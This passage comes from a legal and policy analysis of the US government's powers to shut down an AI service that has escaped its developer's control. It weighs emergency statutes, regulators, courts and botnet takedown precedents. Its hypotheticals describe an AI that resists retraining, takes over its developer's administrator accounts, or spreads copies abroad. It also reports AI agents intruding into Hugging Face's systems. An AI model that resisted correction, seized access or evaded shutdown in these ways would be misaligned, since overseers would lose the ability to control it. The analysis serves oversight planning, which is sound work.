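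Judges blocked all of the restrictions before most of them took effect. In California, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban in September, mainly because it probably restricted far more speech than the government's security concerns required. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. A week later in Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked TikTok's removal from app stores, finding that the app's videos and messages probably fell within IEEPA's exemptions. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions on hosting TikTok and carrying its traffic. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, before the appeals courts had ruled on the judges' decisions.

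An AI company would argue that its assistant's answers are informational materials too. The government could reply that Treasury regulations under several sanctions programmes exclude material that is not "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and that an assistant's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. It could not easily make this argument about TikTok videos. A judge might find the argument persuasive, or might think it odd that the law protects a book more than an assistant's answer to a question about the book.

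The tariff ruling of 20 February 2026 affects a president's power to close an AI service less than headlines suggested. Six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. But they said the Act does authorise blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and closing a service is much more like a prohibition than a tax. Presidents have used IEEPA to prohibit transactions for decades.

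Another part of Roberts's opinion could cause a president more trouble, but only two other justices joined it. The three applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to be clear when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. They refused to exempt emergency laws and treated the lack of earlier examples as a warning sign. Both points would count against a president who relied on a 1942 telegraph provision to close an AI service. Three more justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and the three dissenters would have given presidents more room in foreign affairs, so it is hard to predict how a majority would treat a domestic shutdown.

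### A law for making things

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) has no foreign-threat requirement. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act's main powers let the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, make a company accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Officials use the priority power routinely but have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

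These powers are meant to get the government more of something, but an order to stop doesn't ask the company to perform a contract or deliver anything. The Act once let the government requisition private property, which would have suited a shutdown better, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. To control how a material is distributed to civilians, the president must also find that it is "scarce and critical", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes. The invented assistant isn't scarce, and the Pentagon presumably doesn't want more of it.

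Officials could try to stop the assistant indirectly by assigning its host's computers to defence work. The wartime closure of the gold mines followed roughly this logic, since the government wanted the miners to work elsewhere. But the president would need a believable defence use for the machines, and the company would point out that the government had claimed a shortage only when its assistant stopped taking corrections.

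The Act could be more useful for repairing the service. The government might use it to require other AI companies to supply engineers or computing power to help the developer regain control. But the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for a service it does not provide, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

The most prominent attempt to use the Act on an AI company was meant to make the company supply more, with fewer conditions, not to shut its service down. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted those restrictions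 removed.

Rozenshtein thought the legal answer would depend on the exact demand. If officials only wanted the same model on different terms, the Act's broad allocation language arguably supported them. If they wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, they would be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. No court had to decide the question, because by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported. It chose instead to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government.

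Officials returned to the idea in November, when they considered using the Act to reinstate Jensen Huang at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Act gives the president no authority over a company's personnel. One official thought it could make Nvidia shift its production, which is the kind of use the Act is meant for.

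The Defense Production Act's powers may also have expired by the time a president needs them. Most of them lapsed for a time in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding bill, moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the president signed the funding measure in early September. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but would let presidents use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The responsible House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none.

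### Software from hostile countries

The US government has already stopped working software in a case involving a foreign adversary. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus programs ran on computers across the United States. Antivirus software can read almost anything on a machine, and the department based the ban on what the Russian government could make the company do with its programs. It did not claim that the programs had failed.

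The department acted under supply-chain rules issued under a 2019 executive order based on IEEPA. The rules let it prohibit transactions involving information and communications technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the technologies covered include AI. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July 2024 and updates at the end of September. The investigation that led to the ban took more than two years.

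Americans who already had the software could legally keep using it, but this hardly mattered because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A copy of an AI model, by contrast, could keep answering questions for years after its developer disappeared, so a similar ban would have to cover the computers running it.

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. If ByteDance missed the deadline, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies from supporting its distribution, maintenance or updating there. Because the law applies to these intermediaries, it can work even if the app's owner refuses to cooperate. A company that breaks it risks a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American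 user who gained or kept access to the app as a result, or up to $50 billion for 10 million users.

TikTok challenged the law, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied. They used intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. They held that the law met this test because it served to prevent China from collecting data on 170 million American users. They stressed that their ruling was narrow.

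The TikTok decision would help a government that wanted to suspend an AI service because nobody could correct it. That reason is unrelated to what the assistant says, so a judge would probably apply the same test. The developer could argue that the danger was speculative, and that closing the whole service burdened the speech of 50 million people over a defect none of them had noticed. ByteDance could also avoid the ban by selling TikTok. A comparable order against an AI service would end once the developer regained control.

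An order to hosts works only as long as they believe someone will enforce it, and enforcement of the TikTok law was weak. TikTok shut itself down in the United States for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he extended that instruction several times while a sale was under discussion. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February, after the attorney general assured them they would face no penalties.

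Neither set of rules covers the invented assistant, because its developer is American. The TikTok law might not cover even a Chinese chat assistant. Apart from ByteDance's own apps, it applies only to services on which users can see other users' content, and many assistants keep each conversation private. The Commerce rules would be the better choice against a Chinese assistant that does so.

### Acting without a statute

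A president with no suitable statute might claim that the Constitution gives him the power directly. Truman tried this in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

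Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against its will. Where Congress has been silent, whether he can act depends on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The DPA still gave presidents the power to requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers thought the procedure too slow.

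Congress has not said whether a president may close an AI service, so a shutdown order would start in Jackson's middle category. If the service were attacking military networks, a president could also appeal to his duty to defend the country, and most judges would hesitate to stop him. He would have a much weaker claim against a service that had hurt nobody. If Congress voted down a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act, his position could get worse, because the developer's lawyers would cite that vote as the steel companies cited the one from 1947.

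*Youngstown* also shows that a president's order can stay in effect for weeks before the courts overturn it. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks during the litigation. A president who ordered hosts to disconnect an AI service might get a similar period of compliance, long enough for many emergencies, even if judges later ruled the order unlawful. Companies that depend on federal contracts might be especially willing to comply.

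In case A, none of these powers clearly lets a president order an American developer to switch off a service that has harmed nobody, though the developer might give in if threatened, as Anthropic did in June. In case B, the president would have to order the hosts to act. Section 706 might support that order in a war, and IEEPA might if the threat came from abroad, but neither law would easily bind the hosts in Ireland and the United Kingdom. In case C, the copies abroad are the foreign threat that IEEPA requires, so a president could forbid American companies to host or deal with them, but the copies on foreign machines would keep running.

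## Can US infrastructure and consumer regulators stop a service that has not failed?

Even without a war or a foreign enemy, several federal regulators can make a company change its technology within days, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. But each can give orders only to the organisations it supervises, and no federal agency supervises AI developers as such. Most of the orders in this section would therefore go to the hypothetical assistant's customers, and its developer and hosts could keep running it.

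### CISA commands agencies, not companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian government networks, and a bill in Congress would give it a role in shutting down AI systems. Its strongest existing power is the emergency directive, through which the department may tell an agency to take any lawful step with an information system if a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers the agency's security (44 U.S.C. § 3553(h)).

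That trigger is broad enough that an assistant that ignores its developer could plausibly count as a suspected vulnerability on any federal network it connects to, even before a breach. Directives are also fast. On Wednesday 25 February 2026, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 about flaws in Cisco networking equipment. Agencies had until Thursday night to list their affected systems and until 5 pm on Friday to install Cisco's fixes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). In March, an update from CISA (2026) added further steps, which also covered systems that outside companies host for agencies.

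CISA can order agencies to switch products off as well as repair them. In December 2020, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the program immediately. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software, nearly seven years before the nationwide ban.

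The weakness of CISA's directives is that they bind only federal civilian agencies. AFCEA, a defence-technology association, quoted Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch." That excludes military networks. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a June 2026 directive on security updates does not bind contractors either. CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts. When CISA issued an earlier directive about Cisco firewalls, it could only urge other affected organisations to act. CISA might get the assistant off civilian agencies' networks in two days, but a hospital using the same assistant could ignore the directive.

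Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 so that CISA would at least learn about attacks on companies. Covered companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

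The reporting law gives CISA no power to stop anything, and CISA might not hear about the assistant at all. The law defines an incident roughly as something that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority. If the assistant had replaced its developer's administrator accounts, as in case B, the developer would probably have to report it. But if retraining had no effect, as in case A, the developer could reasonably say that nobody had broken into anything.

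*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an agency such as CISA regularly interview employees of leading AI developers. These interviews would be more likely to uncover case A, because the engineers would know about it first. The paper also says the government should halt further development of a dangerous system within 48 hours of seeing warning signs of runaway AI progress. CISA could not order a private developer to halt development.

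### When the government stops its own use

The government can also refuse to buy a service. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or process intelligence. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, gives federal agencies a similar power over the technology they buy.

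President Trump had already gone further on 27 February, when he ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to stop using them.

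Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. This ban could have threatened the service itself, because the big cloud companies that host AI models also sell to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

Two courts have reached opposite results on the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one under section 3252. She held that the law covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and that a supplier doesn't become one by arguing openly over contract terms. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures.

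On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, though it called the legal questions "novel and difficult" in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because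 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

An assistant that its developer cannot correct would fit Katsas's concern about unreliable models better than Lin's test, because there is no saboteur if the engineers are trying to fix it. But Lin's procedural ruling would be less of an obstacle to the government than it was in Anthropic's case. She held that the company should have had advance notice because the government had shown no urgency, and officials facing a real loss of control could probably show urgency.

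Her ruling also records that once Anthropic supplies a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The Pentagon and its contractors can shut it down. A shutdown order to Anthropic would therefore not affect those copies, even though the company had not lost control of anything.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet Claude stayed on sale to the public throughout the dispute. Anthropic withdrew two models only in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls.

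### Orders to pipelines, airlines, power companies and banks

Other regulators can make private companies stop using a service, provided the companies belong to the right industry.

| Power | Trigger | Addressee | One use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline security directive | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides that transport security requires immediate action | Pipeline operators | In May 2021, after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the TSA made operators report cyber incidents within 12 hours |
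| Aviation security directive | A threat assessment, or a specific threat to civil aviation | Airlines; airports under a parallel rule | In March 2017 the TSA used the equivalent power over foreign airlines to bar laptops from cabins on direct flights from ten airports |
| Grid emergency order | War, an electricity shortage or a similar emergency | Power companies and grid operators | In May 2025 the energy secretary ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open beyond its planned closure |
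| Bank supervision | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a breach of the law | Banks and many of their technology suppliers | In August 2020 a bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million over its move to cloud computing |

The laptop ban is the most encouraging of these examples for a government that wants to act early. The laptops worked, but the TSA acted on intelligence about hidden explosives and gave airlines 96 hours to comply. The TSA could also tell airlines to disconnect the assistant from their maintenance or crew-scheduling systems. But it would have to explain how the assistant endangered aviation, which would be hard if an airline used the assistant only to write advertisements. The TSA can issue pipeline directives without the usual notice and comment, but they lapse after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies them.

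Grid powers are less suited to stopping such a service, because Congress designed them mainly to keep electricity flowing. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, a 2015 law lets the energy secretary give orders to owners, users and operators of critical grid equipment, without notice if necessary. In theory, the secretary might use this power to cut electricity to a data centre. But the president would first have to determine that an attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm had occurred or was imminent, and the order would have to protect the grid. A model that has only stopped taking corrections meets neither condition.

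Bank regulators have the most useful trigger, because they can treat a practice as unsafe before it loses anyone money. A bank would struggle to defend using an AI system to approve loans or move customers' funds if the system's supplier could not correct it. The Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks as if the banks did the work themselves. The regulator fined Capital One after a hacker had stolen data on about 100 million people, but it faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks before it moved to the cloud. A formal order can take months if the bank contests it, but a private warning from an examiner is often enough.

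If all these officials acted together, the assistant might lose its customers among federal agencies, banks, airlines and pipelines within weeks. This would be worth doing, since mistakes by those users could harm many other people. The developer would also lose money, which might persuade it to suspend the service. But most of the 50 million users would notice nothing, and the model would keep running on the same machines.

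### Grounding an aircraft that nearly always works

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can take a whole product out of use. The airliner entered service in 2017 and completed several hundred thousand flights, almost all safely. On 29 October 2018, one belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

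The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to revise their flight manuals but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March, once satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

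The FAA could act as soon as its head believed that an emergency affecting air safety required immediate action. It addressed the grounding order to the airlines and pilots who flew the aircraft, so it did not need Boeing's cooperation.

The MAX is a good precedent for stopping something that works nearly every time, but a weaker one for stopping something that has hurt nobody. The Boeing 787 is a closer precedent, because the FAA grounded it in January 2013 after batteries failed on two aircraft in nine days, although nobody had died. Even so, investigators had visible damage to inspect, which they would not have with the invented assistant.

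Aviation law also requires licences, which the FAA can suspend. An airliner needs an approved design, each aircraft needs its own certificate, and the airline needs permission to operate. If an aircraft no longer meets the approved standard, the FAA can act for that reason alone, and in an emergency it can suspend a certificate immediately. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide within 60 days. An AI developer needs no federal licence to offer an assistant to the public, so officials must instead find a law that the developer has broken or an emergency power that fits. If Congress required a licence, it could make a working means of correction a condition of keeping it, and the developer in case A would clearly breach that condition.

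Some AI products already need a licence. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended the company's driverless-car permits. The state had authority only over California's roads, but Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide within days.

A licence doesn't guarantee that the regulator will decide promptly. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's software, and it grounded the aircraft later than most of its foreign counterparts did.

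### Is lost control an unfair practice?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to a general consumer regulator for AI. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries, and it can ask a federal judge for a temporary order while its case continues. In an urgent case, a judge may grant one within days, before the company can reply.

The FTC has used this power to take machines offline. In June 2009 it sued Pricewert, a company that hosted spam operations and networks of hijacked computers. A federal judge in California ordered Pricewert's data centres and internet suppliers to stop serving it before Pricewert had appeared in court. A government would want roughly the same order in case B. But the FTC had evidence of crimes and victims, and Pricewert's business had little lawful value to weigh against them.

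The invented assistant would be a much harder case. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can't avoid a defect they don't know about, which helps the FTC. But the FTC would have difficulty with the other parts of the test, because no one has been injured and 50 million people find the assistant useful.

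In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras. The FTC had alleged that poor security put customers at risk, but it had not identified anyone harmed by the flaws. The FTC had more success against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, including checks on its accuracy. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The Rite Aid complaint is the best existing model for treating poor oversight as unfair, but it described customers whom staff had wrongly accused of theft. The ban also came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system.

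Under these precedents, losing control of a service is probably not an unfair practice by itself. The FTC would need evidence that serious injury was likely, such as tests in which the assistant gave dangerous medical advice and engineers failed to stop it. The commission has also become more cautious about acting against AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because it decided the original complaint had not shown a violation.

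A deception claim would be easier for the FTC to make if the developer kept telling customers that it supervised and corrected the assistant. But the developer could respond by admitting the problem publicly and leaving the assistant online. That admission would also make it harder for the FTC to argue that users could not avoid the risk.

In case A, these regulators could take away many of the assistant's most important customers, but only the FTC could seek an order stopping the service for everyone, and it would need evidence of likely injury. In case B, agencies, banks and airlines could still disconnect without the developer's help, and *Pricewert* suggests that a judge might order American hosts to cut the service off if the FTC had a strong enough case. In case C, the FTC might have nobody to sue, and orders to customers would do little about copies that need no customers. CISA could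 protect agencies by telling them to block traffic from those copies, but the copies would keep running.

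## What can courts and police do when the developer cannot carry out an order?

Since 2011, American investigators have been shutting down botnets without their operators' cooperation, usually with a judge's permission and without warning. Botnets are networks of computers that criminals or foreign spies have infected with malicious software and control remotely. A government facing case B or C would have a similar practical problem, because it would have to give orders to whoever runs the machines or access the machines itself. But most of these court powers depend on a crime, and there may be no crime when an assistant ignores its developer.

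| Tool | What the government must show | Is a crime needed? | Whom or what it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction under the fraud or wiretapping laws | Someone is committing fraud or illegal interception, or is about to | Yes, but not a conviction | The operators, plus registries, internet providers and others that the judge names |
| Ordinary injunction | A legal claim likely to succeed, likely irreparable harm, and a balance of hardship and public interest in favour of the order | No | The defendants, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey |
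| Order under the All Writs Act | An existing case or warrant that needs the outsider's help, and a reasonable burden on the outsider | Only if the underlying case needs one | Outsiders such as hosts |
| Seizure warrant | Probable cause that a server or web address holds evidence of a crime or helped someone commit it | Yes | The property, whoever holds it |
| Remote search warrant under Rule 41 | Probable cause, plus either a hidden location or hacked computers in at least five federal districts | Yes | The computers, through investigators' own commands |

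### Orders to hosts and registries

A restraining order is a short-term injunction that a judge can grant before the other side knows about the case. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion*, filed in Pennsylvania in 2015, requests one against Dridex, a botnet that stole banking passwords from more than 100,000 American computers. Prosecutors wanted six companies and organisations to redirect traffic from six relay computers to government machines. They also asked for secrecy because the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours.

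The prosecutors relied on two statutes that let the attorney general seek an injunction against fraud or illegal interception. They argued that under these statutes, unlike ordinary plaintiffs, they did not have to prove irreparable harm. Courts disagree about how strong the evidence of a crime must be. Some accept probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe there is a crime, while others require proof that a crime is more likely than not. The evidence in the case of the invented assistant would probably meet neither standard, unless its developer was deliberately deceiving customers about having lost control.

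A court can issue an ordinary injunction even if no one has committed a crime, but the plaintiff must have a legal claim, and danger alone isn't one. The best claim may be public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as clean water or safe roads. State attorneys general can sue over a nuisance before it has injured anyone. But they would have to say which public right the assistant threatens, and some judges are reluctant to extend the doctrine. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers.

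Even with a good claim, the government needs an order that binds the hosts. Under the federal rules, an injunction covers the parties, their agents, and people who know about it and are "in active concert or participation" with them. In 2010, an appeals court in Chicago held that an injunction did not cover a website that had merely left a defendant's defamatory posts online. A host that kept supplying computing power would be doing more than that website did, but its lawyers would still cite the case. The government could avoid this dispute by suing the hosts directly, if it had a claim against them.

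The US government could use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their existing powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that made an innocent phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how burdensome helping would be, and whether the FBI could manage without it.

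The Act's limits drew wide attention in February 2016, when a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to create a weaker version of its own product. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case before a higher court could rule. A host ordered to disconnect the assistant would have a weaker objection, since it routinely disconnects customers and would not have to invent anything. But the Act only helps a court deal with a case it already has, so a judge could not use it to close the assistant just because no other law applied.

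The government might not need an order in case B. The developer is the host's customer and could ask the host to turn off the machines, although the host would need to check that the request came from the company and not from the AI system using the company's administrator accounts. Hosts' contracts usually also let them suspend a customer who endangers others. A court order becomes important if the developer objects, or if a host fears that its customer will sue.

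If the host were unwilling to cooperate, police could seize the assistant's virtual servers (rented portions of larger machines) without removing computers from the building or disrupting the host's other customers. Investigators did much the same in March 2026, when they used warrants to seize web addresses and virtual servers behind four botnets with more than three million infected devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Police would first need probable cause of a crime.

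### One warrant for thousands of computers

Until 2016 a federal magistrate judge could usually issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district. This limit worked poorly for remote searches of computers. In 2013 a judge in Houston refused to let the FBI search a suspect's computer remotely, partly because nobody could show that it was in Texas. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) describes the proposed changes to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect that December.

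A judge can now approve a remote search of computers outside the district if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location. A judge can also do so in an investigation of hacking that has damaged computers "without authorization" in five or more districts, as Coppage explains in *The New Rule 41*. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, pointed out in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* that investigators might otherwise need up to 94 warrants to clean up one botnet.

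Caldwell stressed that the government must still establish probable cause. Critics, including Senator Ron Wyden, worried that one judge could let the FBI into the computers of thousands of victims of the crime. The same worry would apply to case C if copies of the assistant had broken into other people's machines. The rule is of little use in case B, where investigators know where the servers are and nobody has hacked the hosts.

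### How investigators stopped five networks

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and used their passwords to steal from their bank accounts. It infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the government filed suit in Connecticut against 13 unnamed people and obtained a restraining order, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. It also seized 29 web addresses and the five servers that controlled the infected computers. Those computers regularly contacted the servers for instructions, so the judge let the government run substitute servers that replied with a command telling the malware to stop.

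The command stopped Coreflood but did not remove it, so it started again whenever someone restarted the computer. Still, the command gave victims time to respond. A hospital network that discovered Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers could investigate without losing more data. Within ten days, daily signals from infected machines had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and more than 75% abroad, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Officials sent the command only to American computers, so it could not have caused the fall abroad. That fall was probably due in large part to antivirus companies, since Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade their software.

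Emotet was larger and more international. Its operators rented out access to infected computers to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement with Europol, the EU's police agency. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the file as a routine update, which cut them off from the criminals. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million, with just over 45,000 of them in the United States. The file did not remove other malware, and Emotet had returned by November.

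In April 2021 the FBI, with a judge's approval, deleted files from private computers. Hackers had broken into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, scripts that let them return. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* says Microsoft had traced the first attacks to a state-sponsored group it called Hafnium. Owners removed thousands of the scripts, but hundreds remained. FBI agents sent a command through each remaining script that made the server delete it. They then tried to notify the owners by email, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. They did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in.

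The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of home and small-office routers, most of them too old to receive security updates. Chinese state hackers used them to disguise attacks on American infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers from contacting the hackers' other machines. An owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router, but officials warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (January 2024) that it might then be infected again.

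The French company Sekoia found that it could send PlugX, another tool of Chinese state hackers, a command to delete itself, and French police led an operation to use it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI tested the command and obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The wider campaign covered ten countries and sent 59,475 removal commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

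Judges became more permissive over these years. In 2011 officials asked Coreflood's victims for written consent before uninstalling it. Ten years later the FBI was deleting malware without asking and telling the owners at the same time or afterwards. The technical obstacles have also shrunk. Sality, a botnet active since 2003, had no central server to seize because infected machines passed commands directly to one another. The security company CrowdStrike and the US Department of Justice still disrupted it by diverting the machines' communications. Of all these networks, Sality is probably the most like case C.

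### A botnet has no willing users

In the Dridex case, prosecutors told the judge that the government was not "seizing" anything under the Constitution, because victims' computers would keep working normally and the victims would notice nothing. Before the KV and PlugX operations, the FBI also checked that its commands wouldn't disturb the machines' normal work. An order against the invented assistant would be meant to interrupt the service, and its 50 million users would notice at once. Coreflood's victims could opt out if they wanted to keep the malware, and most of the assistant's users would presumably opt out if they had the same choice.

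The assistant's developer, its hosts and its business customers would also all send lawyers to contest the order. In the Coreflood case, by contrast, none of the defendants came to court, so the judge heard only the government's evidence. A restraining order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days, after which the government would have to defend it in a proper hearing.

The more basic difference is that every botnet had a human operator who was breaking the law. American hacking statutes apply to people and companies, and most of their offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If copies of the assistant broke into other computers without being told to, it wouldn't be obvious who had committed the crime. The developer would say it was trying to stop them. The problem is much smaller if someone stole the weights, because the thief is a suspect even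 if police can't name him.

Investigators might get a warrant more easily before they understand what happened. When Hugging Face discovered intruders in its systems in July 2026, it did not know that they were OpenAI's agents. A judge who saw the evidence that week would have had good grounds to believe that human hackers had committed a crime, and probable cause does not require a named culprit. Once everyone knew that no person had intended the attack, a second warrant might be harder to justify. Prosecutors could reply that anyone who knowingly kept such a system running was now responsible for what it did, but no court has settled the point.

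Case C may not involve hacking. If people downloaded leaked weights and ran them on their own machines, nobody would have damaged those machines without authorisation, so Rule 41's botnet provision would not apply. The developer might have a better remedy than the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret ask a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to have marshals seize property to stop the secret from spreading. The owner must show that the person holding the secret obtained it improperly or conspired with someone who did. This test fits a thief, but may not cover a stranger who found the weights online. Weights that are already widely available online may also no longer qualify as a trade secret.

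The technical comparison is more mixed. Investigators stopped Coreflood and PlugX with commands that the malware already accepted, and a model that no longer responds to its developer may have no such command. But the owner of a computer can stop the program running the model without the model's cooperation. A very large model also needs expensive chips that home routers don't have, so its copies would probably be in data centres. Investigators would then have fewer places to search and could contact the companies that run them. Smaller models, however, can run on ordinary computers.

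### Software that nobody could switch off

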